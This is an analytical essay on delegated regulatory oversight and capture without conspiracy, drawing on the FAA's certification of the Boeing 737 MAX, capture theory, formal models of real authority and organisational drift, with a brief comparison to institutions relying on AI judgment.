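# Delegated oversight as capture without a conspirator: the FAA and Boeing, offshore drilling, and reliance on AI judgment

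## Delegated oversight and what capture means when nobody conspires

Under delegated oversight, a regulator keeps legal responsibility for a decision while a delegate, often the regulated company itself, does the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every aircraft made in the United States before anyone can sell or fly it. It has relied on delegates for more than fifty years, and aviation authorities in other countries run similar programmes. The practice came under wide scrutiny after two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

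After an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the US House of Representatives, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) noted that Boeing and the FAA had both suggested the aircraft's certification complied with FAA regulations. The report accepted that it had complied and concluded that a system that could approve such an aircraft must need repair. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said more bluntly that "it was compliant and people died" (AirlineGeeks, *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*).

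Writing about bank regulation before 2008, the legal scholar James Kwak warns in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy, because good policies sometimes have unlucky results. Still, two crashes of one new model in five months, in very similar circumstances, are hard to attribute to luck. The House staff called the failure "regulatory capture", but the causes they list in the same passage are faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers and weak FAA oversight, with no mention of a bribe or a planted official. Whether "capture" is the right word depends on its definition, which scholars dispute.

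### Why regulators delegate

The most obvious reason to delegate is that the FAA, despite its large staff, has far too few engineers to examine everything. Federal law allows it to delegate certification work to qualified individuals outside the agency. The other standard reason is that a manufacturer's engineers know their own product, and the FAA relied on them more as aircraft and engines grew more complex.

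Direct review also takes time and money. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler cites Robert Gerwig's estimate that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs of federal review, including delay. The figure is old and concerns price regulation, so it is no guide to the cost of aircraft certification, but it does show that an agency can have good reasons to want to reduce the backlog of reviews.

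The FAA's current scheme, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, dates from 2005. A company with an ODA maintains a unit of its own employees who make certification findings for the agency. The plan was a sensible one in which company units would handle well-understood, non-critical or low-risk designs, and the FAA would stay directly involved in anything safety-critical or novel. But sorting the low-risk designs from the rest takes the same detailed knowledge whose scarcity led the agency to delegate. If the company's description of a system determines how closely the FAA looks at it, the company already has some real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, while the FAA keeps the formal right to make it.

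### Forms of delegation, from less dependence to more

An agency depends least on its delegate when it sends inspectors who have no tie to the firm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, analysts writing in Resources, a magazine on environmental policy, recommended independent audits of offshore operators' own safety assessments, partly because government inspectors cannot check every site and piece of equipment. The agency must trust the auditor's competence and honesty, but it can test both by repeating a sample of the inspections itself, which is called a back-check.

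Dependence grows when the inspected firm pays the inspector, because the firm may be able to take its business elsewhere. A regulator can end up in this position too. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US federal agency, took fees from the savings institutions it supervised, and Kwak describes it as seeming to court them with the promise of lax regulation.

In the ODA programme, company employees do the checking. During the 737 MAX certification, Boeing staff whom the FAA called "authorized representatives" did certification work on the agency's behalf while being paid by Boeing. The FAA has to trust that such employees can act independently of their employer. It also has to trust them to pass on what they learn, which the House staff found they had no general duty to do.

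Firms can supply the method of measurement as well as the person who applies it. The Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks use their own internal models to calculate their net capital, the cushion that the commission's rules required them to hold. In return the commission gained new powers of oversight, which Kwak says it hardly used. Delegation goes furthest when industry helps write the rule. Companies, regulators and others agree on a voluntary standard, which the agency then adopts as regulation. Even an inspector who applies such a rule perfectly will miss whatever its drafters left out.

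This order reflects how much each depends on industry, not how much harm results. The analysis in Resources found that the offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, used industry consensus standards more than either the FAA or the Environmental Protection Agency did, but it found no sign that such standards in themselves compromise safety. It argued that the important factors were who took part in the drafting, whether the agency sought independent review before adopting the standard, and whether the safety goals were transparent.

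### What scholars have meant by capture

The idea that regulators can come to favor an industry without a conspiracy is older than the theory of regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. The older such a commission got, Olney wrote, "the more inclined it will be found to take the business and railroad view". The political scientist Marver Bernstein quoted the letter in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the book most closely associated with the idea that agencies grow more sympathetic to their industries as they age, which can happen without any plot. The letter is weak evidence, though. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it records one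 interested man's prediction and leaves open whether the commission ever came to share the railroads' view.

Stigler turned the suspicion into an economic theory, arguing that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Firms want the state to give them subsidies, keep out new competitors, control substitute and complementary products, and fix prices. They often succeed because each firm has a lot at stake while each voter has little reason to pay attention. To illustrate, he compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farms had many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

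That last correlation may reflect the railroads' influence, but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay another explanation. Thinly populated states have long rail hauls, but they also have fewer people on the road for a heavy truck to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have chosen the same limits.

Stigler held that researchers should deduce the true purpose of a regulation from its effects. But a firm under delegated oversight saves money from a lax check whether or not the firm did anything to make it lax, so anyone using Stigler's method would infer a purpose in every such case. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

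Their own definition is much stricter. Capture, for Carpenter and Moss, means that regulation turns consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

- offer an account of the public interest that evidence could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
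- show that the industry acted, with intent, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

If intent isn't proven, bureaucratic drift, coincidence or mistakes might explain the same facts. Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring this proof may cause scholars to miss real cases, but they accept that risk because they think false diagnoses are far more common. Stigler described firms that sought rules to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms make regulation weaker or cheaper to comply with than the legislature intended. This matters for delegation because a weakened safety check would count as corrosive capture.

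By contrast, Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, argues that "cultural capture" can produce the usual results of capture "without there being any actual corruption". This happens, he says, because regulators lean toward people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. The evidence comes mostly from experiments that were not about regulation. Trainee officers in the Swiss military who were randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than outsiders. Players whom experimenters labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were in effect random.

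Kwak offers suggestive facts about regulators themselves, such as the 148 former employees of financial agencies who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. He also tells an anecdote about a team from the new consumer finance bureau that visited a large bank in 2010. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the agency that regulated the bank.

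None of this shows that group feeling changed a particular decision, and Kwak does not claim that it does. He concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning that there are always enough respectable reasons to explain them. He also grants that cultural capture need not be capture in the strict sense. Carpenter and Moss would count it only where firms deliberately try to shape how regulators think.

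### Corruption, strategic influence and drift

Much of the disagreement clears up once three routes to the same bad outcome have separate names.

Corruption is covert. An official takes money or the promise of a job, or someone joins the agency to serve the firm. Corruption is the only route to capture that needs a conspirator, and it leaves the most recognisable evidence: payments, concealment and private gain for the person who decided.

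Strategic influence can happen in public. Firms lobby, threaten lawsuits, overwhelm an agency with technical submissions or urge legislators to pressure it. They intend to change the outcome and may say so openly. The evidence to look for is internal documents that state this aim, followed by a policy change that the agency's own reasons do not explain. Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture requires intent but not secrecy, so a proven case would count as capture even if nobody conspired.

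Drift is the loss of control through many small steps, each reasonable or permitted at the time. An agency delegates a routine test, then the analysis behind the test, then the judgement about which tests are routine. It does not replace its own specialists when they retire. An investigator who suspects drift would look for a series of authorised decisions in which nobody chose the final result, and would ask whether the agency could still have reached a different conclusion by its own means. Evidence that control also moved to delegates who had nothing to gain would strongly support drift. If nearly all the errors favour the delegate, drift is at most a partial explanation.

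Real cases will mix these. Suppose an employee who checks for the regulator learns of a hazard, has no duty to report it, and stays silent. This looks like drift because the rules allow the silence, but the silence also suits the employer. Only evidence about why the employee kept quiet could show which it was. A contributor to ProMarket, an online publication on economics and regulation, notes that there is no agreement on the warning signs of capture and suggests legislative intent as one workable benchmark. That helps with delegation because the overseer has usually recorded what it meant to hand over and what it meant to keep, so a researcher can measure departures from that plan without knowing anyone's motives.

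On any definition that requires intent, pure drift is regulatory failure and not capture. There is a good case for requiring intent, because "capture" is an accusation and explains nothing if it covers every lapse that happened to save a company money. Kwak's practical reply is that an agency that guards only against material self-interest stays open to every other kind of influence. Both points can be right. The remedy depends on how the agency failed, since prosecuting bribery does not help an agency that has lost the ability to check a company's work. The comparison with AI does not depend on whether drift counts as capture.

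### The claim, and two ways of relying on AI

The claim to test has two parts. The first is that delegation can move control to the delegate without anyone secretly working to bring that about. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, whom Kwak quotes, describes how this could happen to an agency acting in good faith, because it depends on information from the firms it regulates and lacks the means to review that information sceptically. The second is that reliance on AI judgment, meaning an assessment by an AI system that an institution uses to decide or check something, has the same structure. The institution keeps the right to decide, but the system does the checking, and staff gradually lose the knowledge they would need to overrule it. The second part could be false even if the first is true of aircraft and oil rigs.

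Two AI arrangements need separate treatment. In the first, a developer assesses its own AI system and a government or the public relies on the result, much as in the ODA programme. The assessors work for a company that wants to release the product, so corruption, strategic influence and drift are all possible, and questions about intent have their ordinary meaning.

In the other, an institution uses an AI system as its checker. A benefits office might have a model screen claims, or a software firm might have one review code. The checker has no salary or career to protect, and perhaps no party to the decision gains from its mistakes. Carpenter and Moss's definition then hardly applies, unless the vendor or someone else sets out to tilt the results. Shared schools and social circles also play no part. Status may still matter, because people who defer to a source for its prestige could defer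 to a machine in the same way. An institution can also lose the ability to check its checker, whether that is a person or a machine. The two arrangements can coincide. For example, a developer that uses one of its own models to assess the next has an interest in the answer and also depends on the machine to provide it.

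## Formal models of how control passes to the delegate

An overseer can keep the right to decide and still approve nearly everything the delegate proposes, because the delegate knows more. Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this mathematically in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* and trace the idea to the sociologist Max Weber. They had in mind pairs such as a board and its managers, or a thesis adviser and a student. A safety agency and a manufacturer are less closely connected, so applying the model to them stretches it, but it still gives a precise account of how control can move without a lie, a bribe or a broken rule.

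### Control follows information

In the model, an overseer and a delegate can carry out at most one of several projects, which look identical until someone investigates. Some projects are so bad that neither party would choose one at random. The overseer learns the facts about every project with probability E, and the delegate learns them with probability e. Raising either probability takes effort, and each further increase takes more effort as the probability approaches one.

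If the overseer learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her, and the delegate's advice makes no difference. If only the delegate learns them, he recommends the project he likes best. On average this gives her a share α of her best outcome, so α measures how well his interests match hers. She could refuse, but she has nothing better to put in its place, so she accepts. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead. The delegate therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e, and this is his real authority. The overseer's expected payoff, after the cost g(E) of investigating, is:

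EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

When she investigates successfully, she gets B instead of an expected αeB. She should therefore raise E until its marginal disutility equals (1 − αe)B. She has less reason to investigate when the delegate is better informed or more trustworthy.

For example, if B is 1, the cost is E²/2 and e is 0.9, the best E is 1 − αe.

| Situation | α | E | Delegate decides | Overseer's net payoff |
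|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interests match closely | 0.9 | 0.19 | 72.9% | 0.83 |
| Match worsens and the overseer adjusts | 0.5 | 0.55 | 40.5% | 0.60 |
| Match worsens and the overseer does not notice | 0.5 | 0.19 | 72.9% | 0.54 |

With α at 0.9, the overseer does best to investigate with probability E = 0.19, and the delegate decides about 73% of the time. If α then falls to 0.5, perhaps because the delegate's firm has come under financial pressure, and the overseer doesn't notice, she leaves E at 0.19 when she should raise it to 0.55. Her payoff is about 0.54 instead of the 0.60 she could have had.

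The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for a real agency. The unnoticed fall in α is also an addition to the model, since Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed and known. But the overseer in the example had a good reason to set E low, because the delegate had earned her trust, and that trust later makes her less watchful.

With these numbers, the overseer's loss from failing to adjust is half the square of the product of e and the fall in α. If α slips from 0.9 to 0.8, she loses only 0.004 by carrying on as before, which hardly seems worth a review. After four such slips, the loss from not adjusting is 0.065, about sixteen times as much. Her payoff dropped by 0.29 in all, but most of that came from the change in the delegate's interests, which she would have suffered even if she had adjusted perfectly.

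Whether she would notice the change depends partly on how many decisions there are. Suppose α is the chance that both parties prefer the same project (a special case that Aghion and Tirole discuss), and that she compares her choice with the delegate's whenever both have the facts. She would see a disagreement in 1.7% of decisions before the change and 8.6% after it. The increase would be hard to miss over several hundred decisions, but over 20 decisions after the change, there is about a one-in-six chance that she sees no disagreement. The example therefore fits best where decisions are few and large, or where nobody keeps a tally.

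### Other reasons to look less

E can be low for reasons other than trust. Aghion and Tirole also consider an overseer who must divide her attention among several delegates. With the same numbers and four equally trusted delegates, she investigates each one's work with probability just under 0.05, and each delegate decides 86% of the time. Urgency has a similar effect. When delay costs money, the overseer investigates only briefly, and if she trusts the delegate enough, she approves his proposal without checking. Adding overseers doesn't necessarily help, because those who share the benefit of a good decision may each leave the checking to the others.

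Holding e fixed at 0.9 leaves out an important part of the model, which is that the delegate chooses how hard to work. Oversight takes up the overseer's time, and it also makes the delegate work less, because the more she looks, the more likely she is to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that the best-run organisation always keeps its managers somewhat overloaded, because overload makes their promise not to interfere believable.

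Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as cheating on taxes, and closer checks always improve behaviour. Certifying an aircraft involves both monitoring, such as checking whether a firm falsified a test, and something closer to Aghion and Tirole's search for information, such as looking for hazards in a new design that nobody has thought of. In that search, a regulator that redid all the work might leave the firm with less reason to do it well. This effect is presumably weaker for a manufacturer than for an employee, because a manufacturer also has to worry about lawsuits and its reputation.

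In the model, the delegate also has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose he knows something that would make the overseer's investigation easier. If he tells her, she is more likely to learn the facts and choose for herself. Her favourite project gives him a share β of his best outcome, whereas if she stays uninformed he gets his best outcome with probability e. So he gains from telling her only if β is greater than e. With e at 0.9, her favourite would have to be worth more than 90% of his own to him. This silence requires no agreement to conceal anything, but it is deliberate and self-interested, so a real case would be closer to strategic influence than to drift.

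The model fits catastrophic risk badly in one respect, because Aghion and Tirole assume that the delegate's favourite project is, on average, better for the overseer than no project. That could be false in aviation or offshore drilling. If an approval normally brings a gain of 1 but a disaster brings a loss of 1,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is enough to make blind approval worse than refusal. An overseer who understood this would refuse until someone showed her that the project was safe. Aghion and Tirole allow for this in a variant of the model, where an uninformed overseer uses her veto to obtain evidence that rules out the harmful project, provided she can verify that evidence. An ignorant regulator can therefore still put the burden of proof on the applicant, but this achieves little if the regulator cannot judge the proof.

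### Capture by agreement

An older group of models involves a deal between a supervisor and an agent, whose work the supervisor inspects on behalf of a principal. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1986, argued that coalitions within a hierarchy can considerably reduce both supervision and communication. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, describe two deals the supervisor and the agent might make. In the standard one, they agree to misreport what the inspection found. In the other, the agent pays the supervisor beforehand not to inspect.

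Suppose a firm would lose 100 from an honest report. It will pay up to 100 to suppress the report. If a fifth of any bribe goes on hiding it, the inspector can receive up to 80, so the government must either make honesty worth at least 80 to the inspector or reduce what the firm stands to lose. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) applied this kind of analysis to regulatory agencies and found that the organisational response is to reduce the stakes by weakening the regulated firm's incentives. The firm keeps less of any money it saves, so it has less to gain from a friendly regulator.

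In *The politics of government decision-making*, Laffont and Tirole argue that a group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, and they measure inefficiency by the gap in information between the parties. This departs from Stigler's view that industries bid for regulation and the highest bidder captures the regulator. In their theory, as in Aghion and Tirole's, the regulated party's influence depends on what the other side does not know.

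A government can break up a bargain between an inspector and a firm by rewarding honest reports or by rotating inspectors before they grow close to a firm. Neither step raises E when the overseer checks little because she trusts the delegate or is overworked. Collusion and inattention can be hard to tell apart from outside, because in both cases the overseer checks little and approves a lot. A thorough search that finds no bribe is evidence against collusion, but it doesn't show whether the overseer still controls the decision.

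### Industries that only insiders understand

Aghion and Tirole's overseer can always learn more by putting in more effort, but some regulators may not be able to. *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty 2013) describes the debate over reform after the financial crisis of 2007. Some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, while opponents of intervention wanted the government to do little more than stop bailing out failed firms. The Dodd-Frank reform law largely took a middle course, leaving the industry's structure alone and giving its regulators more powers and capacity. This approach is more likely to work if regulators can develop their own expertise.

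McCarty's later model, in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), deals with industries where the firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do. A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate the firm, and the agency can learn only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself. McCarty's main result is that as policy grows more complex, outcomes move closer to what the firm prefers.

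Appointing a tougher regulator may not solve the problem. When the agency's preferences differ from the firm's, the firm invests less in regulating itself because it fears the agency will take advantage of the investment. The agency then has less to learn from. Similarly, the delegate in Aghion and Tirole's model withholds information to avoid being overruled, and neither model requires the firm to corrupt anyone.

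How far McCarty's result applies depends on whether the firm is the only source of knowledge. An agency that can run its own tests, hire a rival's engineers or commission outside research has another way to learn. That expertise is expensive, but the agency can choose how much to buy within its budget, as the overseer does in Aghion and Tirole's model.

### Drift under ordinary pressure

In the economic models people choose how hard to look, but the engineer and safety researcher Jens Rasmussen was interested in organisations where nobody chooses the overall level of safety. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures work as movement within a space bounded by financial failure, an unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which he compares to the random jostling of gas molecules. The variations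 do not cancel out, because management pushes for efficiency and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures lead towards the limit of safety. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them up.

Backup defences can hide this movement. When several defences must fail before anyone is hurt, a breach of one has no visible effect. Someone who cuts a corner because they are relying on the other defences may not know that another department has already weakened them. Rasmussen illustrates this with the car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, its harbours, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and operation had each tried to be cost-effective in their own area, and their decisions together set up the accident. He thinks that if a safety measure had prevented the final mistake, another mistake would very likely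 have set off the accident at another time.

Rasmussen's account of the shipping industry comes closer to delegated oversight. Classification societies are private bodies that inspect ships and certify that they meet technical standards. He draws on accidents to supertankers and car ferries to report that shipowners influenced these societies, that the two cooperated without keeping legislators properly informed, and that competition had neutralised national authorities. Some of the shipowners' influence was presumably deliberate rather than drift, but commercial pressure also acts on people who have no wish to weaken oversight.

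The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied one organisation much more closely in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a seal in one of its booster rockets had failed. Engineers at NASA and at the contractor that made the boosters had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. They analysed it, judged that a margin of safety remained, and accepted it. Similar damage then alarmed them less because they had seen it before. Vaughan called this process "the normalization of deviance". On the evening before the launch, some of the contractor's engineers argued against flying in such cold weather, and managers overruled them. In her view, the managers were following the organisation's rules and customs, and did not knowingly gamble with lives to keep to a schedule.

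Vaughan's case illustrates the earlier example, because each flight that came back safely gave people a reason to trust the last judgement, and each judgement became the starting point for the next. But departures from a written standard are weak evidence of drift on their own. Rasmussen points out that people practically never follow instructions to the letter, even in nuclear plants, and that civil servants can stage a strike by working to rule. Anyone who looks for deviations after an accident will find some, and would probably have found them even if the accident had never happened.

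### What a clean record proves

An organisation that accepts a risk because nothing has gone wrong so far is making a statistical argument, and we can calculate its strength. Suppose an overseer rechecks n of a delegate's findings and finds no fault. If the true failure rate is p and the checks are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/n. So after 100 clean checks, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and at that rate roughly one overseer in twenty would see a perfect record.

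A trusting overseer gathers this evidence slowly because she checks few decisions, so she takes longer to discover that she should check more. With E at 0.19, she properly investigates about 19 decisions in every 100, and 19 clean results are still consistent with a failure rate of about 15%.

The calculation also assumes that a check always catches a fault when there is one. If checks catch only a share d of the faults, the bound rises to 3/(nd), so it doubles to 6/n if they catch half. If the checker is certain to miss a fault, d is zero and there is no bound. More checks therefore don't help when the checker and the delegate share an error. For example, if 2% of a delegate's findings are wrong because of a misprint in a standard handbook, inspectors who use the same handbook can repeat 10,000 of them and agree with every one.

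Independence in this sense means making different mistakes, and having a different employer doesn't guarantee it. Two engineers with the same training may overlook the same thing. Two AI models may too, and researchers can directly measure how much their errors overlap.

Shared error matters most where safety depends on several defences. Rasmussen explains that for the rarest and worst accidents, such as a nuclear meltdown, designers cannot wait to learn from past cases. They install several independent protective systems and rely on operators to verify each one in use. If three defences each fail once in 100 uses and are independent, all three fail at once in one use in a million. The method is very attractive because about 300 clean tests are enough to support the one-in-100 figure for a single defence, while confirming one in a million directly would take about 3 million. But if a common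 fault disables all three once in 1,000 uses, the true risk is about a thousand times higher than calculated. Testing each defence separately wouldn't reveal this, because it measures how often that defence fails, not whether the others would have failed with it.

### How often it happens

These models cannot show how often drift occurs. Aghion and Tirole do not estimate α, E or e, and they regard measuring real authority as the main obstacle to testing their theory. They suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, asking whom the decisions benefit, or seeing whom people in the organisation court for favours. But a low count of overrulings is hard to interpret. It could mean that the overseer has a great deal of control, since a delegate who expects to lose may never make the proposal, or that the delegate is good at the job.

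Carpenter and Moss make a related complaint that in research on capture, "good stories, rooted in elegant models, too often take the place of rigorous evidence." They say the closest mathematical treatments, including a later book by Laffont and Tirole, offer no empirical tests of the theory. Highly simplified models also encouraged people to see capture as almost inevitable and to overlook remedies short of deregulation. The same could happen with drift, which is if anything easier to allege because the accuser doesn't need to find a culprit.

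Rasmussen and Vaughan have evidence from real organisations, but they worked backwards from disasters. To estimate how often drift leads to an accident, a researcher would also need to know how many organisations under similar pressures drifted just as far without one. If most did, drift would be common and usually harmless, and finding it after an accident would explain little. Similarly, the growth in the tasks that the FAA delegated to Boeing is weaker evidence if delegation often grew in the same way and the aircraft flew safely.

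## What investigators found about the certification of the 737 MAX

At least six official teams examined how the FAA approved the 737 MAX. Like Rasmussen and Vaughan, they worked backwards from accidents, but they had far more documents and interviews than most researchers on capture see. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure alone received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. This evidence makes it possible to trace one piece of software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), from design to certification and ask who knew enough to object at each step.

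### How a company certifies its own work

After the crashes, the US Transportation Secretary appointed the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. According to its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), the law requires an applicant to show that an aircraft meets the regulations and the FAA to find that it does. Under ODA, company employees can do both. A Boeing engineer runs the test or writes the analysis that shows compliance, and a colleague in the ODA unit reviews it and makes the finding. The FAA decides which findings to keep for its own engineers, and it issues the certificate.

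The programme's rules, in part 183 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require the company to give members of its unit enough authority to do their job and to protect them from conflicting duties and other interference. The FAA had let particular types of organisation certify some of their own work since the 1950s, under several narrower schemes. Consultants' slides in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Certification Diagnostic Results* (2023) show ODA replacing these schemes and opening the arrangement to almost any manufacturer with a suitable internal compliance organisation.

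ODA also changed whom the FAA supervised. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), Democratic staff describe a shift from directly supervising individual engineers' work towards "systems oversight" of the company's unit. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 25 engineers and technical project managers for about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the agency, or one for every 60.

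The office was short of capacity while the MAX was in development. Draft slides in the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Management Team ACMT Gallery Walk Station Materials* (2023) include a forecast that Boeing's submissions needing an FAA response would grow by 15% a year, to 840 a quarter by the end of 2017. The forecast used Boeing's own data, though, and a company that wants more delegation has a reason to predict a backlog.

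Boeing applied to amend the certificate that the FAA had first issued for the 737 in 1967, rather than seek a new certificate for the MAX. The FAA therefore reviewed only what had changed and what those changes affected. The Special Committee found that information from Boeing played a key role in the FAA's early decisions about whether the MAX qualified as an amendment and which parts of the work needed the agency's direct oversight.

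The Joint Authorities Technical Review brought together specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities under an independent chairman. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had followed the rule for amended designs. The reviewers thought the rule worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with how changes add up, how systems interact or how people respond to them. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, told Senate Commerce Committee staff that the company took a "slice and dice" approach to certifying the MAX, and that MCAS escaped proper scrutiny as a result.

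### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed windup turns, the tightening turns that test pilots fly to see how an aircraft handles near its limits. It later adapted the software to work at low speeds too. Air pushes less hard on the tail of a slow aircraft, so the stabiliser had to move further. A single activation could now move it by as much as 2.5 degrees, up from about 0.6 in the original version. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote that MCAS had gone from "a relatively benign system" to "a much more aggressive system".

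The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a false reading from just one could trigger MCAS. According to the FAA (2020), if that sensor kept giving a false high reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down by a fixed amount. The pilot could counter this with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset the system, and five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, regardless of its position. After several of these cycles, the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the surface that the control column moves. On the Lion Air aircraft, which crashed in October 2018, someone had miscalibrated the sensor during a repair and nobody had noticed.

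AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reported that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, which allowed the design to depend on one sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds.

One whistleblower told Senate Commerce Committee staff about an informal simulator test of the four-second assumption. Three crews took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify a runaway stabiliser, and between 49 and 62 seconds to correct it, and all three recovered. The whistleblower claimed that real reaction times were as much as four times the assumed one, but even the slowest crew's eleven seconds was less than three times as long. With only three crews and a simulator of an earlier 737 that had no MCAS, the test can't show how pilots would have coped in the MAX, but it does suggest that four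 seconds was optimistic.

Boeing had a more direct warning. The House staff found that a Boeing test pilot had taken about ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

### What reached the FAA, and when

The inspector general of the Transportation Department, which oversees the FAA, published a timeline of the certification without recommendations (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). In May 2012 Boeing briefed FAA officials with 482 slides, which contained two lines about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2020). Boeing presented MCAS as a minor modification to an existing system that worked only at higher speeds, so it was "not an area of emphasis", in the inspector general's words, quoted in The National's *Boeing concealed key 737 Max design changes from US regulator, report says*.

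In 2013 Boeing employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and a greater need for pilot training. So they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which already moved the stabiliser automatically. One of the FAA's authorized representatives at Boeing agreed. The House staff called this "a plan to downplay MCAS". The wording was not exactly false, because MCAS was part of the speed trim system, but Boeing chose it to attract less attention.

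The FAA at first kept final approval of MCAS for its own engineers but later delegated it to Boeing, the Insurance Journal reports. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and sent the FAA no documents detailing the change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). It is therefore hard to say simply that Boeing hid the stronger MCAS from the FAA, but the information didn't reach the people who could have used it to reopen the safety analysis.

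Boeing's safety assessments reached the FAA only in November 2016 and January 2017, and the agency certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. FAA managers told the inspector general that such late submission was not unusual, AIN reports. The inspector general later found in an audit that the assessment also left out the assumptions about how fast pilots would react, on which its hazard rating depended (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA's engineers got a full account of MCAS only after the Lion Air crash.

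The House staff concluded that Michael Teal, the chief project engineer for the MAX, also didn't fully understand MCAS when he approved it. If so, he could not have explained the danger to the FAA even if he had wanted to.

Most of the early decisions made sense for the system Boeing first described. A function that rarely operates, and whose failure a pilot can easily manage, doesn't obviously need a second sensor or an FAA specialist. But those decisions needed review once Boeing changed the function, and Gates reports that the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it which changes were significant. The old rating could therefore stay in place after the design changed without anyone lying, although this arrangement also suited anyone at Boeing who wanted to avoid more scrutiny.

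### What the counts and surveys measure

*Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, published in The Columbian, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans (about a third) to Boeing in 2013. By 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 plans (87%), and by March 2017 all 91. The Special Committee instead counts 93 plans, of which the FAA initially considered 35 suitable for delegation and kept 58. The two sources may have counted at different times or in different ways, but both show that the FAA at first kept most of the plans.

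The Special Committee attributed the shift to the FAA's growing confidence in the design, the risk analysis and Boeing's ability to manage the work. The shift could have been proper if the FAA had first resolved the difficult questions, so even a final count of 91 out of 91 does not show that it had stopped paying attention. With MCAS, however, the agency delegated a question it had not understood. The counts measure formal delegation, not whether the FAA still had real authority, which depended on whether its engineers could have recognised a bad finding.

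Industry-wide figures have the same limitation. Four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, but in that percentage a cabin placard counts as much as a flight-control system.

Surveys of the people who did the checking give more direct evidence about their independence. In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, during the MAX's development, 39% of authorized representatives reported undue pressure. An internal Boeing review that year found that about a third of safety unit employees were worried about interference (Stars and Stripes, 2021). The two figures may come from different questions or different groups.

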